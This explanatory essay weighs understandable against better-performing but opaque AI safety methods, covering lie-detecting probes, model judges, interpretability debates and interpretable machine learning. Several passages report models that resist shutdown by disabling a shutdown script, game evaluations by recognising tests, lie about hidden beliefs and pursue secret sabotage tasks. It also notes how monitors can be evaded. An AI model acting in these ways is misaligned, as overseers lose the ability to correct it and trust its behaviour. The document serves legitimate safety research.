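# Weaker methods that can be understood or stronger ones that cannot: a choice in AI safety research

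## What legible, extensible and opaque mean, and what is being traded

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it concerns oversight, which means checking what a system does, during training or in use, to correct it. Some oversight methods are simple enough that an outsider can follow each step and see why they gave a particular result. Others, usually trained models, work for reasons nobody can explain, and sometimes they work better. Researchers disagree about how to choose between them, and about whether a method people understand should be valued more because later work can build on it.

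Suppose, for example, that a team wants to know when a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, asserts something it believes to be false. The team could use a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model that people can inspect. Or it could have a second, larger language model read the first one's reasoning and answer, and grade how likely a lie is. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared both kinds of detector at the UK's AI Security Institute, using 13 models they had trained to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The large grader reached a median of 0.82, and a probe of a standard design reached 0.52.

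That gap overstates the grader's advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the hidden belief showed up in the model's written reasoning, which the grader reads. The probe also separated lies from honest answers better than 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, was 0.75. Much of the problem was a cut-off that the team had set on unrelated chat data. Still, anyone who needed a lie detector of this kind next week would probably choose the grader.

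### Looking inside a model and reading what it writes

A language model processes text by turning each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it then revises at each layer. These intermediate numbers are its *activations*. They take whatever form training produces, and nobody assigns them meanings.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. The standard deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, pairs of prompts that differed only in asking it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. After each prompt they inserted the same true fact as the model's reply and recorded the activations after layer 22. They left out the last five tokens, so that the sentence could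 still have ended truthfully or falsely. Logistic regression then found the weights w and constant b that best separated the two conditions. For a new reply with normalised activations x₁ to xₙ, the score is the average of w·xᵢ + b over its n tokens, and a score above the cut-off counts as deceptive. (Cooney and colleagues let a search choose between linear classifiers and a small neural network, so their version was not always linear.)

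The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, in ordinary text that people can check without special tools. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from what is visible, especially this text. The text helps only to the extent that it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what actually produced the answer, whether or not it sounds plausible.

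A *model judge* is a language model that scores another model's outputs. In the opening example, the judge was GPT-5.5 Pro. It received the transcript, including the chain of thought, and rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counted as a lie. The judge is itself a huge trained network, even though it gives its verdict in plain English.

Researchers call a method *white-box* if it uses a model's internals and *black-box* if it uses only inputs and outputs, which usually include the chain of thought. White-box methods can still be hard to understand. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests four probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a secret side task. One of them, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, and takes in activations from many tokens and several layers at once. Its weights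 are no easier to read than those of any other small transformer. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.89 for a set of linear probes, but on the other larger models all four designs came within 0.05 of one another. Sparse autoencoders, lenses and activation verbalisers, which turn activations into features, words or sentences, also vary in how well a person can understand them.

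Black-box methods do not always perform better. On one large agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a language-model monitor when both had a 1% false-alarm rate. That monitor, unlike Cooney and colleagues' judge, had no access to the agent's reasoning.

### Legible, opaque, extensible

A method is *legible* if a competent outsider can follow its steps and explain why it succeeds or fails. It is *opaque* if it works but nobody can say how. It is *extensible* if people who did not make it can improve it, combine it with other things or move it to new systems. *Cumulative research value* is what a method adds to later research, apart from its usefulness to current users. The *legibility tax* is the performance a team gives up to make a method or an output easier to check. In the opening example, choosing the probe gives up at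 most 30 points of balanced accuracy, and some of that is an artefact.

A legible method may not be extensible, and an opaque one may be. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, imagine a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Any programmer could understand it, but it offers little to build on, because a model that lies strategically need not write the admission down. A real but less clear-cut example is the method Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in 2023, which asks a model unrelated yes-or-no questions and fits a simple classifier to how strongly it leans towards yes or no on each. The method is easy to explain, but it scored 0.50 on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars. When they tried to extend it by feeding in activations, its median accuracy on easier, prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

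The axial probe is opaque and extends well. Hollinsworth and colleagues released the trained probes with 163,016 labelled transcripts. Each label depends only on the transcript, so another team can run the transcripts through a new model, record its activations and train a new probe without knowing what the old one learned. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for nine models. On the three largest, results improved with more data and showed no sign of levelling off.

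### Four things that may be legible

Calling a method legible does not specify which part of it someone can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes the transparency of a whole model, of its components and of its training algorithm, and separates all three from explanations given after the fact. For safety methods, a slightly different division is useful: the mechanism, the output, the specification and the evidence.

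The *mechanism* is how the method gets from input to result. A linear probe's mechanism is simple, since it only multiplies and adds. But a linear model is interpretable only if its input features are too, as the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, and activations come without labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues know exactly how their probe computes a score but are much less sure what the score measures. The probe often scored honest confessions of past misdeeds as deceptive, which led them to suspect that it tracks something close to morality as well as honesty. It also gave higher scores to honest answers whenever the scenario involved deception.

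The *output* is what the user sees. The linear probe's output is fairly legible because it scores every token, so a reader can find the words that raised the overall score. In one role-play, a student blames a late assignment on an invented family emergency. The probe gave high scores to the lie and low ones to the apology around it, so the average fell below the cut-off and the probe missed the lie. A reader can easily diagnose that failure and see a possible repair. In another role-play, a game-show contestant truthfully says he has not seen an episode, but the probe gave him a score at the very top of the range. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had no clear explanation for that score.

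A model's output can also be readable when its mechanism is not. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) reports a proposal by Doran and colleagues under which a model can be both comprehensible and opaque, but considers the distinction unnecessary in practice. The distinction does seem necessary for oversight, because a judge can give a clear reason for its verdict even when that reason played no part in producing it.

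The *specification* states what the method is supposed to do. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because it implies intent, and instead target "knowing falsehoods": replies containing at least one statement that the model believes to be false. They count the model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if training required the model to absorb it. A critic can attack this definition without understanding the axial probe, for example by pointing out that it excludes misleading but true statements, as they acknowledge. The older linear probe's mechanism is easier to understand, but its target is vaguer because only a pair of prompts about pretending defines it.

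The *evidence* is the case for believing that the method works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 95% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and they published their code. Cooney and colleagues reran it and found that it set the cut-off from individual tokens pooled across all replies, not from one averaged score per reply as the written description specified. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-play data from 96% to 73.2%. Finding the error required open code and patience, but no theory of what the probe detects. The choice of measure can mislead as much as a bug can. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds close to perfect, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Which of two detectors catches more can depend on how many false alarms their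 users will tolerate.

### Legible to whom

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby treated opacity as a relation between an object and its observer, a view that *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024) takes up. *Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (2019) likewise ties legibility to what a reasonably skilled person can comprehend. On this view, whether the probe is legible depends on who is reading it. The probe's maker remembers which layers failed, and a researcher elsewhere can recover most of that from the code. A regulator may be able to check the false-alarm rate without understanding the weights. A capable AI system might trace computations too long for any person to follow.

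Policy documents tend to focus on whether people other than researchers can understand AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders be able to understand how an AI agent reached its decisions. It distinguishes this from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that some opacity comes from complexity and some from companies withholding information as trade secrets, which they can end by publishing it. When the aim is research that others can build on, it matters most that researchers on other teams can understand the work.

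### Deploying a method and researching it

People often conflate the decision about which method to deploy on a real system now with the decision about where to spend research effort. The choice of what to deploy depends on how much a method catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and on what it costs. Teams can also combine methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an approach by Parrack and colleagues, who value a probe by how much a monitor improves when it can see the probe's scores. When choosing where to spend research effort, it matters what the next team will be able to do with the result.

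The linear deception probe is a weak detector that has still been useful for research. It barely beat chance on Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, so few people would deploy it alone against that kind of lying. But it has several parts that can be changed separately, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied them across 2,000 probes. The choice of honest and dishonest prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%, so anyone trying to improve the probe now knows to work on the prompts. They then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best of these for each test set after seeing the results raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single all-purpose probe.

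The recipe was the part other people could use, though, and using it didn't require interpreting the weights. Legible work can also contribute to opaque methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues borrowed a technique from the same 2025 work, asking the model a follow-up question and probing its reply, for their opaque axial probe.

The reverse mistake is to set research priorities by which tools work best today. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, black-box tools beat white-box ones at uncovering those behaviours. That is a good reason to audit with black-box tools now, but it matters for choosing what to study only if researchers expect the ranking to last.

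The standard of proof matters as well. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think the strong hope is well out of reach. A detector that responds to something merely correlated with lying can be enough for the weak hope.

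Researchers may also have to trade theoretical guarantees for speed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe this trade in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Some approaches could offer firmer theoretical guarantees but may not be ready when developers need them, while others are ad hoc and rough but available sooner. Because the team thinks very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, it favours measures that developers can add quickly to current training methods.

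Three positions have formed around these choices. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues for long-term work on understanding why safety methods work, because the better a method is understood, the more likely it is to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to try the simplest available method first and to measure progress on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal nobody can yet measure. They accept partial understanding if the results hold up. On the third position, a developer can deploy whatever performs best while researchers keep trying to understand it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer support for this mixture in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they compare six research orientations by their trade-offs and ask how mechanistic and behavioural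 evidence can work together. Supporters of the three positions disagree about whether a field can keep progressing without knowing why its techniques work, whether understood methods carry over better to new systems, whether proxy tasks track the goals they stand for, and whether there is time for long-term research on understanding to produce results.

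## The case for preferring methods that can be understood

People who prefer understandable methods argue that a method whose successes and failures people can explain may help the next research team more, even if opaque methods often perform better today.

### What people gain from knowing why

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes two arguments in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One is that understanding a model can distinguish between hypotheses that its outward behaviour cannot. A model that passes every test may be safe, or it may be scheming, behaving well under test so that it can pursue other aims later. Both hypotheses predict the same test results, so more tests of the same sort don't help much. Gao compares this to debugging. Print statements display a value or two each time a program runs, but each run gives the programmer only a few bits of information,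 and the picture they add up to can be wrong. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, which often exposes several false assumptions at once, including some the programmer had not noticed making.

Deception is the hardest thing for behavioural tests to detect. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares testing for it this way to asking people whether they are terrorists, which yields some information but is unreliable.

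A debugger, however, shows variables that programmers have named, whereas activations have no names. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gives an example of the trouble this causes. One layer of an image model may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for a dog's head. A linear probe trained on that layer will still find a "dog detector", because the parts together predict the head very well. Someone could follow the probe's arithmetic and still wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. Gao's argument therefore supports methods that people understand in depth much more than methods that are merely simple.

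His other argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers want knowledge that will still apply to it. If someone fixes a program by toggling settings until it runs, they have no idea which later change will break it again. Knowing why the fix works would let them say which changes are dangerous, or at least notice trouble early. Olah makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen takes a finer-grained theory.

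Gao adds that work that cannot scale to the largest models may still be a necessary step toward understanding them. His own team trains small models from scratch so that their internal circuits are simpler. He expects that fully understanding GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to understand GPT-2. Researchers can study small models without deciding in advance what they will find, and patterns that recur can then make the search easier.

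This plan depends on the same patterns turning up in different models, which Olah calls universality. He reports that many features recur across image models. In language models he found such structure much harder to see, because they store more features than they have neurons and the features overlap. Even small models are still far from being understood. By Gao's own account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones to measure progress.

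### Olah's reasons

In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the account was his own interpretation. It lists four benefits of seeing inside a model, of which Olah ranked auditing first. If developers can check what a model has learned before they release it, they can throw out a bad one and try again. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah expected such checks to help as long as the model was not actively deceiving the tools.

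For later research, the most important benefit is deliberate design. Olah wanted people to improve models by working out why they behave as they do, whereas most of the field tries many techniques and keeps whatever raises a benchmark score. He also expected that seeing models analysed would change researchers' habits. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when that analysis is missing.

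A recent example of deliberate design comes from models that make predictions from tables of data. *TabAbax* (Cheng et al., 2026) modifies an existing network of this kind. An earlier study of the internals of such networks had found that many of the later layers do little, so Cheng and colleagues left those layers alone and changed the artificial tables used for training and the layers that first read a table. Their network rated 115 points above the original on a public leaderboard. On regression tasks, where the aim is to predict a number, the new training data alone added 228 points. The finished network is as opaque as the original, but the team used partial knowledge of the original to decide what to change. Another team might have tried better training data without reading the study, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

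Olah's other two benefits are more speculative. Trainers could reward a model for reaching an answer in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. But he and his co-authors warned that this might train the model to look good in the interface used to inspect it. People could also use a model as a "microscope", reading out what it has learned about the world without letting it act. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents.

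He accepted that the same understanding would probably speed up the development of more powerful AI. But he argued that this would happen only if deliberate design beats automated search for better models. In that case, the field would also shift towards designing systems it understands, which he thought would outweigh the acceleration.

### Intellectual debt

Another argument concerns the drawbacks of leaving things unexplained. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gives that name to the gap between finding out what works and knowing why. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain accepts this kind of debt. It would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows its mechanism, and explaining aspirin later gave researchers leads towards better painkillers. But he worries that machine learning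 lets people take on such debt in almost every field at once.

Gaps in understanding also compound when unexplained things are used together. Ten unexplained drugs make 45 pairs to test for bad interactions, and over a thousand combinations if patients may take any number of them at once. A theory of how each drug works would let researchers skip most of those tests. The same problem arises when one machine-learning system's output becomes another's input, and there may be no single owner keeping track of what remains unexplained.

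Zittrain's example is a used biology book that two Amazon sellers had listed at $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist, watched the prices for a few days and worked out the rules behind them. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%.

Both of those rules are easy to understand, but that did not prevent the failure, because neither seller was looking at how the two interacted. The rules were simple enough for an outsider to diagnose the problem with a little arithmetic. Two large trained networks would have been much harder to diagnose. The example supports the claim that legible methods are easier to repair, but it gives no reason to think that systems made from them fail less often.

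Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where people have relied on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for the missing theories first where the stakes are highest. The record would guide the choice of research topics, and people could still use the opaque method in the meantime.

### The "alchemy" dispute

Machine-learning researchers had argued over the same question two years earlier. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that the field had collected many tricks that work well but that nobody understands.

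Their follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), clarifies that they wanted controlled experiments that explain why something works, like those experimental physicists run, not more mathematics or slower invention. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

Two details in it bear on whether later researchers can build on a method. The first is that engineers had adjusted the designs of neural networks until the usual training algorithms could handle them. An algorithm that fit the training data faster could therefore give worse results on new data. Nobody could safely improve the algorithm or the network design alone, because each had come to depend on the other's quirks. The second detail corrects the talk, which had presented a training failure as a sign of how fragile these algorithms are. A colleague later traced the failure to an ordinary software bug, a rounding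 change that turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. Until someone explained the bug, two experts had misread its effects as evidence of fragility.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied with annoyance in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists like simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

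He also said that the field had neglected neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because neural networks came with no guarantee that training would converge, though in practice it did. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

LeCun's history is compatible with what Rahimi and Recht asked for, since theory that arrives late can still be worth having. (Whether progress can continue without theory is a historical question, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr's work on the "epistemic base" of techniques is relevant.) The neglect of neural networks is a stronger objection to preferring understood methods. If researchers had funded only methods they could explain, they would have missed the most productive one in the field. The preference is therefore risky as a rule for what a whole field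 may study, but much safer as a reason for some people to work on explanations while others keep inventing.

### How much accuracy a legible model costs

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes LeCun's assumption that the methods people understood were also the worse ones, at least for many practical problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. To show how casually people assume this, she reproduces a graph from a US defence research programme in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The graph's axes have no units, and its curve isn't based on data.

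Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin and her collaborators trained a model that fits in one sentence: predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their 2017 paper, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compares the two on data from Florida. Over ten test sets, the rule list was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points for each.

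The algorithm that finds such lists puts an explicit price on legibility. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the training accuracy that the user will give up to have one rule fewer. For the Florida data it was 0.005, so a further rule had to remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place. Short models have a practical advantage too. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

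However, COMPAS is an awkward example for the general claim. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model was no more accurate than the other predictor, but it doesn't show whether a complicated trained model would be. Both predictors were also wrong about a third of the time.

Her work on New York's electricity grid is better evidence on whether legibility helps research. The team wanted to predict failures from messy records, including repair tickets and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when people could read a model, spot an error in the data or a false assumption about its origin, fix it and train again. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.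 Legibility improved performance here only because the team repeated this process several times, and a benchmark with fixed data would not have shown the effect.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on that data.

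Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions, and she calls these the *Rashomon set*. She hypothesizes that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains some function that a simple model can approximate. Even where a simple and accurate model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train.

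Later measurements on tabular data mostly support a weaker version of her claim, in which the loss in performance from using a legible model is often small but seldom exactly zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, which sums one readable curve per input. The loss also depends on which legible model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) scores several models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. On one of them, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932. On a third, a single decision tree scored 0.448 against XGBoost's 0.638.

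Rudin also wrote that no algorithm clearly dominates on this kind of data, but that claim is now harder to defend. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets and found that large pretrained networks dominated on the smaller ones. Its leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and gives a standard random forest 1,000 points. By late 2026 TabAbax had 1,676 points, which implies that it beats the forest about 98% of the time, yet it ranked only eleventh. However, Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins and ignore the margin, so a model could rate far above another while being only slightly more accurate.

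All of this evidence comes from structured data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin herself says that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw pixels and sound. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's throat, and that are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The last step in these networks is easy to follow, but its input comes from an ordinary deep network.

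None of her examples is a language model. Nobody knows whether a language model could be both good and possible for a person to follow, and the Rashomon argument does not settle the question. Her evidence also does not carry over directly to linear probes, because the activations used as their inputs have no labelled columns.

### The argument step by step

The strands fit together roughly as follows.

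1. A research investment should count for what it lets later researchers do, as well as for what it does now. (A value judgement.)
2. Future AI systems will differ enough from current ones that a method's score today is a poor guide to how it will do then. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
3. Some dangerous systems will behave just like safe ones in the tests people can run. (Empirical.)
4. People who know why a method works can tell those systems apart, and can say when the method will stop working. (Empirical.)
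5. Much of what people learn from one system carries over to the next. (Empirical.)
6. The performance given up is small, or later research will win it back. (Empirical.)
7. The understanding will arrive before people need it. (Empirical, and a forecast.)

*Conclusion:* when choosing what to research, people should often prefer a method they can understand to one that performs better today.

Rudin's numbers measure only how much performance people give up by using interpretable models, and only for structured data. These models also offer a different kind of understanding from the one Gao wants. Anyone can follow the three-rule arrest model, but it contains no theory of why people reoffend, and Rudin is clear that such models are predictive and not causal. If policing changed, the rules might stop working, and nobody could tell that from the rules themselves. The performance of legible models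 is therefore weak evidence that researchers can gain the deeper knowledge Gao wants without giving up much performance.

The claim that understanding AI systems lets us tell dangerous ones from safe ones has the least direct support so far. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) and lists cases where studying networks led to better ones, but he admits that he cannot point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at its internals. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. Neel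 Nanda and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from similar evidence.

### Whether full understanding is possible

The main objection in the replies to Gao's post is that full understanding is unattainable. The commenter who raises it considers several things "full" could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, the difficulty is that a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any human can hold. If the person may take as long as necessary over each question and look up only the relevant parts, they still can't be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

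A weaker aim would be answers that are well supported but not proven. The commenter has become less hopeful about this aim because when researchers switch off one component of a network, others often compensate, and some components counteract the answer that the rest are producing. The commenter also questions why a project that now aims only for well-supported answers should be called ambitious.

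Olah offers a partial answer. He imagines translating a network into code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but that people could still read. Programmers can manage large codebases without memorising them because other programmers divided the code into parts with limited connections, but training doesn't guarantee such divisions in a network. The scale is also daunting. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

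Another defender of the project, replying to Gao, argues that it could eventually achieve more than many practical safety methods. Those methods find a warning signal and optimise against it, and the more people do this, the more they push the model to hide whatever triggers the signal. Another commenter adds that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to detect. Someone who understood the cause of a bad behaviour could correct that cause directly, and the defender hopes, without claiming to know, that methods based on deep understanding would also be harder to fool. The defender also suggests judging a research programme by where ten years of work might lead, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the labour. By that standard, work that looks very limited now could still be promising.

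The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. The commenter who calls the goal unattainable likes most of the research toward it, thinks much of it is more likely to apply to future systems, and wants it included in the overall mix of research. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but defends the attempt as a large bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

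The argument for understood methods also requires only partial understanding, which was enough to guide the TabAbax team. But that understanding must extend beyond the cases people have already examined. A mathematician among the commenters asks whether researchers might be able to explain a model's behaviour well on each small region of data but have no explanation that holds for the whole, and nobody in the thread answers. If models turn out that way, researchers could explain everything a model did in testing and still have no warning of what it would do in a new situation.

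## The case for using whatever works best now

Other researchers would choose which methods to use and develop based on measured results on real safety problems, whether or not anyone can explain why the methods work. They agree that understanding is useful, but people can feel sure of a wrong explanation, and it takes a test to find out. Someone with a correct explanation should be able to predict or fix something that others can't, and a test can show that too. Rewarding results therefore also rewards real understanding, except where nobody has yet managed to use it. Gao would object that some of that unused understanding may matter most on future systems, which nobody can test today.

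Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the results-first position in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good on practical problems, but it does not ask everyone else to stop reverse-engineering. It wants people to judge that work as they would any other approach, by what it achieves on tasks.

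### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some concept. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two prompts that differ in the concept and taking the difference v between the two sets of activations. To suppress the concept, they replace each activation h with h − αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength. Lindsey's team needed only one pair of prompts to partly suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved about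 8% of the time.

A student could follow the recipe, but even the best account of what the vector did inside the model was very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues point out that the 8% could be misleading, because the vector might carry something related to misbehaviour along with awareness of tests. Subtracting it could then have caused the behaviour that it seemed to reveal. They doubt that this happened here, but they tell researchers to check for it.

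The team had also grown disappointed with its earlier programme. Tools that break activations into simpler parts leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Today's models also reason at length and use software tools many times, with random sampling at every step, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. The team thinks a network contains some prominent, readable structure that accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made little progress on the tail, and the team is willing to ignore it or to look for limits on how much it can matter. This is risky because if a future system's dangerous behaviour comes from the tail, a method that relies on the readable part could miss it.

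Meanwhile, the models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised for years about models that notice when someone is testing them, but saw almost no examples before 2025. They can now study this, along with deception and cheating, in commercial models. They can also test a method by training a hidden goal into a model and seeing whether the method finds it.

The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress mostly breaks down into shorter steps. One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, so researchers who take up only projects with a foreseeable payoff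 may miss the most important ones. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They argue that the field already does too much of it, because it is the work many researchers most enjoy. They find it hard to tell whether too many people work on complete reverse-engineering in particular.

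### How a proxy task works

The systems that most worry safety researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can measure success on them directly. The DeepMind team starts with how a piece of research could help, then picks a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a *North Star*. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective task on current models that tracks progress towards the North Star. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the aim is to evaluate future models properly, the North Star is to stop models acting differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one model that already shows it.

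The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. Its own work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, did badly by this standard. For much of 2024 the team measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, without knowing how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. When it turned to practical tasks, it found that classifiers built on these supposedly clearer features mostly did not generalize better to new kinds of data, contrary to its prediction.

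In a project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue. They set themselves a task in which every training example contained the cue, and they had to keep the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the directions corresponding to the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. They could quickly tell which ideas had failed because it was clear each time whether the model had learned the cue.

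Proxy tasks can also test understanding. The DeepMind researchers had earlier claimed that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This predicts that removing the direction should make the model comply, which anyone with access to the model's internals can check. For projects that start from curiosity, the team suggests setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a prediction like this one. The prediction should also mean something to people who don't trust the tool that produced it. Suppose a researcher thinks one feature of a sparse autoencoder represents awareness of tests. The feature's label is weak evidence for this. The researcher would have stronger evidence if a vector built from prompts about tests changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

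### Why the simplest method often comes first

The team tells researchers to begin with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and to develop something more elaborate only if these fail. It followed this advice when investigating models that resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model works through maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that requesting the next problem will trigger its shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown script even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

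The chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested to the DeepMind team that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The team then added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini always complied. The researchers stopped there, without examining the model's internals. Their explanation may not cover other models. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team could not find out why, because those models are closed.

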